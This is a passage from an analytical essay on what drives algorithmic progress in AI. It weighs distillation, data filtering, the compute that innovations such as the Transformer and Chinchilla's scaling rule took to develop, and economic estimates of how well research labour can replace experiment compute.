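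The teacher's compute per student falls as more students share the same teacher. With ten students, each accounts for 10 units of the teacher's compute plus 3 of its own, a 7.7-fold gain over training BERT directly. With a hundred students, the gain is 25-fold. Analysts usually count only the student's 3 units and leave out the teacher's compute.

Writing synthetic text also takes compute. Generating a token uses about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, a third as many as training on one. If a teacher model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion parameters, the writing takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP and training the student takes 6 × 10²². An analyst who counts only the student's training will credit better data with saving compute, even though generating that data took more than thirteen times as much compute as the student's training, not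 including the teacher's own training. If laboratories keep building larger teachers, their students will keep improving, and analysts who count this way will mistake growth in compute for growth in efficiency.

Distillation helps less with the most capable models. Ho points out that a laboratory whose largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to match that run's capability with less compute, but can't use it to train a more capable model with another 10²⁵ FLOP. Byrnes treats distillation as the main explanation for a different trend, the roughly threefold yearly fall in the cost of *running* a model of a given quality.

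Ho finds synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case, but isn't convinced that they explain the measured rate of progress. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. However, Ho notes that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than old innovations whose benefit grows with scale.

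### Whether the gains survive at scale

Patel and Han suspect that the data improvements they tested matter less for large models. Poor text harms a small model, which has little capacity to spare, but a large model can still learn the useful parts of a messy dataset.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested data filtering on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They made five filtered versions of the sample, the strictest keeping only 2.1 per cent of the tokens. They then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the raw sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times. For the smallest model, four of the five filtered versions gave better results than the raw text however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually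 gave better results than all five.

Large models were hard to harm with bad data. Mohri and colleagues added text with its words in random order to the training data, in amounts up to eight times that of the real text. With enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the scrambled text than without it at every amount except eightfold, where its loss was still falling when training stopped. The model could apparently still learn from scrambled text which words tend to occur together.

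Filtering leaves less text to train on, and earlier research found diminishing returns after about four passes over the same text. DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered corpus that keeps about 1 per cent of Common Crawl, has 3.8 trillion tokens, so four passes provide about 15 trillion. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 760 billion parameters, which takes about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest recent pretraining runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with that much compute would have to loosen the filter, find more good text or generate some.

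Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and a milder filter that keeps 13 per cent of the text. By extrapolation, the full, unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat its filtered version only at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest training runs to date. This estimate is uncertain because the archive is 24,000 times larger than their biggest sample, and because they tested only dense models, with no synthetic data or post-training. Their more general finding is that the best degree of filtering depends on the compute budget. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) had already reached the same conclusion for models that learn from both images and text.

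A filter's compute-equivalent gain tends to shrink as training runs grow, and it can fall below 1. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM instead grows with scale. If all data progress came from filtering, Patel and Han's factor of 12 would overstate the gain from better data in frontier models.

But newer corpora are also much larger, and the benefit of size grows with compute. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, four passes over it are enough to train a model with 1.8 billion parameters, which takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Beyond that, extra compute helps less and less, so a corpus large enough to keep supplying new text has a growing advantage. Patel and Han's largest runs used much less compute than this, so the factor of 12 could also be too low.

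Dataset size also helps explain the puzzle of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. A developer with only OpenWebText would have to repeat it more than 1,600 times to train on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V3 did. Perhaps no amount of compute would then be enough to match DeepSeek-V3, in which case the gain would have no finite value. A fairer comparison would let the developer collect more text by GPT-2's method. Millidge makes a similar allowance by imagining an endless supply of Llama 2's data.

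Larger runs may also reveal interactions that Patel and Han's grid could not. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested Canon layers, an addition to the Transformer that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. An earlier comparison, with 1.3-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, found no gain on ordinary web text. With at least ten times as many tokens and a better corpus, Transformers with the layers outperformed those without them in every matched comparison. The researchers can't tell whether the extra tokens or the better text made the difference. In either case, a test on the older data would have led them to reject a useful change.

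### What data progress is made of

Most of the corpora that Patel and Han compared are different selections from Common Crawl. The improvements came from researchers finding better ways to extract text from web pages, remove duplicates and train classifiers to recognize useful documents, not from companies buying them from experts. The factor of 12 is therefore largely a result of research labour and of the compute that researchers used to test their choices. This is consistent with the view that progress came from researcher effort, though it counts against the view that it came from new architectures.

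Paid experts matter more in post-training. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes an OpenAI project that reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. More researchers, human or automated, would not directly increase the supply of such experts, but they could design tasks that need less expert time or get models to write and check the examples.

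Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could make many of the historical improvements in pretraining data by trial and error, training models on different versions of a corpus and keeping the version that worked best. So even if data drove most past progress, automating AI research could still speed up progress a great deal. Nanochat describes a small example of automated trial and error, though not one specifically about data. An automated research system experimented on a 12-layer model, and its changes carried over to a 24-layer model, cutting the training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

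Data may be harder to test this way than Greenblatt's point suggests, because the corpus that does best in small runs can be the wrong choice for larger ones. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, the version of the text that did best with little compute fell behind another version when compute increased. An automated researcher would have to test at several scales and extrapolate, or run larger experiments. Noise adds to the compute needed, since results can vary even between identical runs, as nanochat's seven did.

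There is also a limit to the gains from selecting from the same pages. Forethought argues that past improvements in data quality mostly brought training data closer to the level of the best human work, by filtering out worse material or paying for demonstrations. To go beyond that level, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any they had seen, for instance by thinking about each problem for much longer. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it. It also says that data in many areas is already near the human level, and that if progress there hasn't slowed, the slowdown from this limit is probably small. Long thinking uses a lot of compute, so future data progress may depend on compute more than filtering web pages did.

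## Whether major innovations could have been found with small experiments

A researcher who uses small runs to choose a training corpus can pick the wrong one for a large run. If small experiments were this misleading for most innovations, only laboratories able to run large experiments could have made them, and growing compute budgets would explain the discoveries as well as the size of their benefits. But a discovery has several parts, which need very different amounts of compute. Someone has to conceive the idea, which needs none. Someone has to see a signal, an experimental result good enough to justify more work. And before a company commits a frontier run to the idea, its engineers usually want confirmation at close to that scale.

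Sanderson and colleagues define an innovation as compute-dependent if its largest benefits appear at high compute, and add that researchers may well identify such an innovation first in small experiments.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was used to develop 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. Peter Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, identified the innovations from the reports on those models and their predecessors. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the researchers' chips could perform.

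| Innovation | Year | Compute of the published experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training data structures over many chips | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,000 |
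| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla's rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | not known |
| DeepSeek's compressed attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | not known |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | not known |

Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Since the result is mathematically identical, researchers don't have to train a model to check that it still learns, although they may need many chips for a short time. For example, one method of dividing a model among chips took almost no FLOP but ran on hardware equivalent to about 480 Nvidia H100s.

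Among the other 27 innovations, compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold. Performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money.

Barnett then found that about half of the innovations could have been developed with no more than GPT-2's training compute, and about half with no more than eight H100s. The limit on total FLOP mainly excludes recent work on architecture and training objectives, while the limit on chips excludes methods for running thousands of chips together.

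The eight-chip result is less certain, because Barnett could find no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations. Ten of those 13 are among the twelve innovations that took more than 10²² FLOP. If their developers used large clusters, as seems likely, eight H100s could have produced fewer than half of the 36.

Of the 36 innovations, 21 used no more compute than GPT-2's training, which took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, but none of the eight from 2024 did. Discoveries that need little compute may be running out, but the change could also reflect who made the recent ones. Six of the eight came from the company that then used them, five from DeepSeek and one from Meta, and both companies had plenty of compute by the standards of earlier researchers. Barnett's figures measure the compute people used, and a team with a large cluster has little reason to find out how small an experiment would have been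 enough.

### Failed runs and later checks

The catalogue covers only experiments reported in successful papers, so it leaves out failed ideas, early exploration and the earlier research that an innovation built on. Barnett therefore treats the figures as a lower bound on the compute used. The innovations might have required less, since researchers short of compute could have run smaller tests and stopped bad ones sooner.

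Multiplying each published figure in his table by the same factor shows how much this matters. The nine negligible figures stay negligible.

| True compute relative to the published figure | Innovations within 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 25 of 36 |
| The same | 21 of 36 |
| 10 times | 15 of 36 |
| 100 times | 12 of 36 |

The result is fairly robust to a factor of ten in either direction. At a factor of 100, though, three quarters of the remaining innovations needed no training runs.

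The catalogue also omits later validation in most cases, but it has one example of how much compute it can take. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP to test fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to supply a missing passage from the text on both sides of it. DeepSeek used more, 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, when it checked the method two years later.

Barnett also could not count innovations that closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not publish. These companies run the largest experiments, so their private discoveries may have needed more compute than the published ones. The catalogue covers only pretraining, so it excludes reinforcement learning.

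### The Transformer on eight chips

The Transformer has by far the largest estimated gain of any innovation in the catalogue, and it was among those that took the least compute to develop. Training all the models in the 2017 Transformer paper, including the ablations, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. At a third of its theoretical speed, that machine would have needed a little over two weeks. Eight H100s, also running at a third of their theoretical speed, would need about four hours. One of the rival translation systems that the Transformer matched had taken 30 times as much compute as the whole Transformer project.

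An even smaller experiment could have given a sign of the Transformer's advantage. Forethought cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that a modern Transformer is already about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a run that the 2017 machine could have finished in under a minute. However, the 2017 team didn't know what to build or which settings to try, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Sanderson and colleagues also cite a study of speech models in which LSTMs did better than Transformers at small sizes, so the scale at which the advantage appears may depend on the task. Barnett's figure also excludes the earlier translation networks in which other researchers had developed attention.

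The Transformer's inventors worked at Google, but they used a machine that many university groups could have afforded, so it's hard to argue that the result required a large laboratory's compute.

Developers later confirmed that the Transformer worked at the frontier, using almost no extra compute, because they were training larger models anyway. They never trained an LSTM with 10²⁵ FLOP to measure how far it fell behind. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) could not have shown a several-hundredfold gain, and it did not need to in order to recommend the design.

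### The Chinchilla correction

The other large scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues identify, Chinchilla's rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and data, took far more compute to find. Barnett puts the figure at 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2,600 times that for the Transformer. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Barnett's figure excludes the training of Chinchilla itself, which confirmed the rule and took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times as much.

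They needed so many runs partly because the loss hardly changes near the best split. Under their fitted law, using half or twice the best number of parameters at 10²⁰ FLOP raises the final loss by only about 0.02. Finding the best size for one compute budget therefore takes a series of careful runs, and finding how that size changes with compute means repeating the series at several budgets.

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published the rule that Chinchilla later replaced, so the mistake lasted a little over two years. Hoffmann and colleagues offered two explanations for it. First, Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was designed to end there, so the results understated how well short runs could do and biased the fit towards large models. Second, Kaplan's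 team had used mostly small models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, but the relation between compute and the best loss bends slightly as models grow.

Researchers could have corrected the schedule using small runs. The bend is a better argument for scale, since seeing it requires training larger models. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at nine compute budgets, the largest 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and extended the trend about 200-fold to Chinchilla's budget. So the discovery took experiments somewhat larger than GPT-2's training run, but much smaller than the frontier runs it was meant to improve.

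There was also little reason to look for the correction earlier. For a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, it would have saved only about a sixth of the compute. GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, used about 3,000 times as many FLOP, and at that scale the wrong split wasted millions of dollars. A laboratory planning several runs of that size could easily justify 400 smaller ones to correct the rule. Growing budgets therefore probably helped mainly by making the correction worth seeking, and less by making it possible.

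### Multi-query attention

In a Transformer, several attention "heads" relate each token to the earlier ones in parallel. While the model generates text, each head keeps its own record of every earlier token, and the chip must reread all these records for every new token. Multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer introduced in 2019, makes the heads share one record. With 16 heads, this shrinks the stored records to a sixteenth of the size.

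*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article in Epoch AI's newsletter, uses multi-query attention as its main example of an innovation that depends on compute. Henry Josephson, who is also one of Sanderson's coauthors, says that Shazeer tested the method mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious constraint, so its benefits were not obvious at first. As models grew, memory became a bottleneck, and the developers of large models such as Google's PaLM adopted the method.

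The figures that Sanderson and colleagues quote from Shazeer's paper don't fit this account very well. On a translation task, quality and training time were nearly the same with either method, with training taking 13.0 and 13.2 microseconds per token. But the time to write each token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, a 12-fold speedup. The 2019 paper therefore showed the benefit on a small model. Developers came to care more about it later because they were serving larger models with longer texts to many more people.

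Multi-query attention is also a doubtful example of training efficiency. Its compute-equivalent gain was about 1 in Shazeer's tests and slightly below 1 in those by Sanderson and colleagues. The technique saves compute and memory when people use a model, but most measures of algorithmic progress exclude those savings.

Grouped-query attention, the successor to multi-query attention, took a more ordinary path into frontier models. It is a compromise in which small groups of heads share keys and values. It was introduced in 2023 and is part of Llama 3. Barnett estimates that its development took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP on hardware equal to about two H100s. That is modest for a feature of a frontier model, though it is 48 times the compute used for the original Transformer paper.

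### Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to decide which attempts to reward, underlies the reasoning models that appeared from 2024. It is the strongest candidate for an innovation that small experiments could not have revealed, because if a small model never answers correctly, there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

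Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a standard version. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a reward r. Its advantage, which determines whether training makes the attempt more or less likely, is

advantage = r − (mean reward of the 16 attempts)

If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶.

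| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Problems that teach the model something |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | nearly 100% |

Khatri and colleagues use 48 problems in each training step. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would learn from fewer than one of these problems on average, while a model that succeeds one time in ten would learn from 39. A weak model therefore wastes nearly all its compute, though the waste shrinks gradually as the model improves.

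In the 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho suggests that two techniques would plausibly have been a waste of time on models like GPT-2: reasoning training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The ideas could have come, or did come, at smaller scales, but developers had to scale up to find out whether they worked.

A researcher with a weak model could choose easier problems, so that the model succeeds often enough to learn. That would show that the procedure works as designed, but not that it can produce long chains of reasoning on difficult problems, which is what made it valuable. Forethought mentions several studies in which small models level off far below larger ones, but considers the evidence on scale dependence inconclusive. Nobody has published a curve of compute-equivalent gain for this technique like the one for the Transformer.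 The main benefit is probably on tasks unlike those in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

Khatri and colleagues give some idea of how much the starting model matters. They applied the same training recipe to a model with 8 billion parameters and to a much larger mixture-of-experts model. The larger model surpassed the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. This comparison excludes pretraining compute, which was the source of the larger model's advantage.

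So researchers could have found this technique with small experiments only after someone else had trained a large model for other reasons. Even at the modest ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters takes 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about four times GPT-2's total. Once such a model exists, applying the technique can take much less compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early demonstration, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute.

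### Predicting large reinforcement-learning runs

Khatri and colleagues also tested whether early results predict later ones. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes, and fitted the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solves to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the total gain, and B is the steepness of the rise.

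The curve shows how the better method can look worse in a small test. Take two imaginary methods that both start at zero and have B = 2. One has a ceiling of 0.5 and reaches half of it after 2,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 0.6 but takes 4,000 hours to get halfway. After 2,000 hours the scores are 0.25 and 0.12, and most researchers would drop the second method. After 16,000 hours the second method is ahead, 0.56 to 0.49.

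The real experiments produced reversals of this kind. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its performance ceiling, and larger batches had a similar effect. Khatri and colleagues could often predict the reversal by fitting the curve to the first part of a run. For the largest run, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the result at 100,000.

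This is good evidence that researchers need not run every candidate to the end, but weaker evidence that small experiments are enough. Most of the predictions covered only a doubling of compute, and the fits left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because those results were too erratic. Each comparison in the first round used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours on some of Nvidia's newest chips. A researcher with one ordinary eight-chip machine would need more than two weeks for each one.

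Later work suggests that extrapolating to twice the fitted compute is near the limit of what is reliable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Both fit the observed results almost perfectly. Predictions were highly reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. The S-shaped curve differs from the simpler formula by levelling off, which typically happens only late in training, at a stage most researchers with limited compute can't reach. If both formulas fit equally well before then, researchers can't tell from early results where the ceiling is, or whether there is one within reach.

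Results from small models can be misleading, as can results from short runs. Khatri and colleagues tested calculating the model's final layer with more precise arithmetic. In their basic recipe, this raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In their complete recipe, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. A team that started from the complete recipe and tested only the smaller model might well have left the change out.

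### Ideas that fail at scale

Small tests can also make a bad idea look good, and practitioners complain about this at least as much as about small tests hiding good ideas. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an OpenAI talk about the model, reports that the company carried out "a number of very large de-risking runs" before the final one.

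Because of such errors, confirming an idea can take a lot of compute even when finding it takes little. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas with 10¹⁹ FLOP each, repeats the best 100 with 10²¹ each, and tries the best ten with 10²³ each. The three rounds take 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, so about 90% of the compute goes to the last ten ideas. A laboratory without enough compute for the third round could still have found all ten, but it would have to include them in its main run unconfirmed or wait for someone else to test them.

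Paino's remark is about candidates, and the laboratories don't publish how many fail or at what scale. If small tests got most decisions right, laboratories could skip many of the largest checks. They still pay for those checks, which suggests that small tests often get decisions wrong, although a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars would want some confirmation anyway.

### Davidson and Josephson on small runs

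Tom Davidson addresses the need for large experiments in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first points out that if better algorithms make training twice as efficient, a laboratory with the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, such as those using 1 per cent of a laboratory's compute, and that greater efficiency doesn't increase the number of these a laboratory can run.

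Davidson gives the sceptic two replies. The first is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the compute. The second is that progress has not slowed, as it should have if it depended on near-frontier experiments. The number of these that the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the size of the largest training runs has grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

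Josephson calls this a fair point but thinks it leaves out how much the meaning of "small" has changed. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to GPT-4's training run, but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. He suspects that these mid-sized experiments, guided by theory and researchers' judgement, are enough to identify innovations that depend on compute. Laboratories would then need far more compute than an independent researcher has, though not constant frontier-sized runs.

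Barnett's data fit both accounts. The compute used to develop a published innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, while the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold. At those rates, the experiments would grow by a factor of about 660 over seven years, as Josephson says, but shrink by a factor of about 29 relative to the models, as Davidson's argument requires. The recent entries are closer to Josephson's account, though. DeepSeek's experiments on compressed attention took about 5 per cent as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's final training run. That total covers several models, so the individual runs were smaller.

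Davidson's observation that progress has not slowed is weaker evidence than it looks, because old innovations that become more valuable as training runs grow can keep measured efficiency rising after researchers stop making new discoveries. A better test would be whether researchers kept finding new ideas. Barnett's catalogue gives some evidence that they did, since 21 of its 36 innovations date from 2022 to 2024. But developers tend to cite recent work, especially their own, and a count does not measure how much each innovation was worth.

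Josephson writes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate". This is reasonable for validation but too strong for development, because the inventors of the Transformer, his main example, developed it on eight chips.

This disagreement directly affects economic estimates. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu find that extra research labour can readily make up for scarce compute in their baseline model, but not when they assume that research depends on near-frontier experiments. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether results from small runs can be extrapolated to larger ones.

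### Why a growing advantage is easier to notice

Scale-dependent innovations become easier to find as budgets rise. James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built Transformer would stand out there, because it might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. Tillman thinks larger experiments reduce the research taste that a discovery requires, because a new method has to beat an older one that people have spent years tuning, and a larger advantage lets it do so even when it is badly built.

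The figures Forethought cites for small runs show how this could work. Suppose a first attempt at a Transformer is implemented so poorly that it wastes nine tenths of its compute. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, where a good Transformer is 6 times as efficient as an LSTM, the poor one would be less efficient than an LSTM, and its inventor would probably give up. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, where a good Transformer is about 28 times as efficient, the poor one would still be almost 3 times as efficient. The extra compute would let the inventor see the idea's promise despite the poor implementation, yet 10¹⁷ FLOP is only a four-hundredth of what the 2017 team used.

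Tillman's point doesn't apply to innovations whose advantage is small and the same at every scale. In the OpenAI talk, one speaker expected future progress to come from stacking gains in data efficiency, "10% here, 20% there". A gain of 10 per cent is no easier to see in a large run than in a small one, and it can be hidden by the variation between identical runs. To find such gains, researchers need to repeat experiments carefully many times, which is practical only if each run is small.

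## The case that researcher effort drives progress

Gains of 10 per cent add up only if people keep looking for them, and on the traditional view this search drives algorithmic progress. The argument has three premises: people find the innovations, efficiency rose as research input rose, and more or better research would have extracted more from the same compute. Almost nobody doubts the first premise, but the argument depends mainly on the third, which is much harder to test.

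### People find the innovations

METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours per 1 per cent. The contributors had spent most of their time on failed ideas. At that rate, the contest's 33-fold speedup would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. The true total is probably lower, because METR's figure is for the latest gains and the early ones were presumably easier.

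Runs in this contest are so short that people's time is probably scarcer than compute, which may not be true at a frontier laboratory. There, the premise shows only that progress needs research, and it needs chips too. Efficiency can also keep rising for a while without new ideas if existing innovations save more compute in larger runs.

### Efficiency rose as research input rose

Research input and algorithmic efficiency have both grown since 2012, but so have training runs and datasets. Because they have all grown steadily, the trend can't show whether research or scale caused the efficiency gains. A sudden jump in research input would be more informative, and AI assistance may now have produced one.

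METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

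The acceleration supports the effort explanation if most of it came from extra research labour, including automated labour. But its size is uncertain, ranging from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4-fold when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Ruling out training compute also doesn't show how much a larger supply of chips for experiments contributed.

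### More from the same compute

The history of the Chinchilla scaling rule supports the remaining premise. The earlier rule from Kaplan et al. was wrong partly because of a learning-rate schedule that researchers could have corrected with small runs, so better research in 2020 would have saved compute in 2021.

But the correction also took more than 400 training runs, so more researchers might not have found it sooner without more chips. Suppose 100 researchers share a cluster that can run 100 experiments a week. If the laboratory hires another 100, the larger staff can choose experiments more carefully, catch more mistakes and learn more from each result, but the cluster can still run only 100 experiments a week. How much the new staff add depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

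### A production function with labour and compute

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu write algorithmic progress as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and θ is a constant. The power φ captures whether further improvements get easier or harder to find as A rises. The power λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way. The equation resembles the growth model published by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues also take as their starting point, but their simplest version has labour as the only research input. Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs as

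F(K, L) = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). At 0, the laboratory needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

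The table shows how F changes when a laboratory adds researchers but keeps its compute fixed, starting from equal amounts of each input and with γ = 1/2.

| σ | Twice the researchers | A thousand times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 330 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the number of researchers raises research input by between a third and a half for any σ from 0.5 to 2.58. Over that range, the effort explanation of past progress doesn't depend much on σ, provided labour did not far outgrow compute. But a thousandfold increase, which is closer to what forecasters expect from automation, produces very different results across the same range. Past data contain few changes that large, which makes it hard to estimate the value of σ that matters most for forecasts.

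If AI systems do the research, L grows as algorithms improve. With σ above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1 (equivalently, when r is above 1). With σ below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits F, and growth becomes explosive only if φ is above 1. But if φ were above 1, even a constant number of human researchers would produce explosive growth, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

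### What four companies' choices imply

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way companies responded to prices. If laboratories minimize their costs, then

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p the price of compute. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a commercial database, and compute prices from rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

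In this baseline version σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. But the baseline assumes that a given amount of experiment compute is equally useful whatever the size of frontier models. In the other version, what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run:

E = x · K/K_train

K_train is the compute used for training, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the frontier size, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and experiments are perfect complements.

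A hypothetical example shows why the answer reverses. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using 400 times as much compute per researcher. Its use of compute has risen far more than the price has fallen, as expected if compute is a good substitute for labour. The implied elasticity of substitution, σ, is log 400 / log 10, or about 2.6.

Now suppose that the compute used in a frontier run also grew a thousandfold. A near-frontier experiment then costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the laboratory runs 0.4 times as many per researcher. That cut is small for such a large price rise, which suggests that the laboratory can't easily substitute researchers for experiments. The implied σ is log 0.4 / log 0.01, or 0.2. Both calculations use the same chip purchases and hiring, and they differ only in the unit for measuring experiments.

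Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, but it would rise if researchers learned to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of a frontier run. If x rose in proportion to K_train, the near-frontier version would reduce to the baseline. In Barnett's catalogue, published experiments grew more slowly than frontier runs, which suggests that x has risen at least somewhat. Researchers learn to extrapolate by doing research, so their effort may be part of why laboratories need fewer large experiments.

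### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different samples and methods.

| Version | σ, baseline | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

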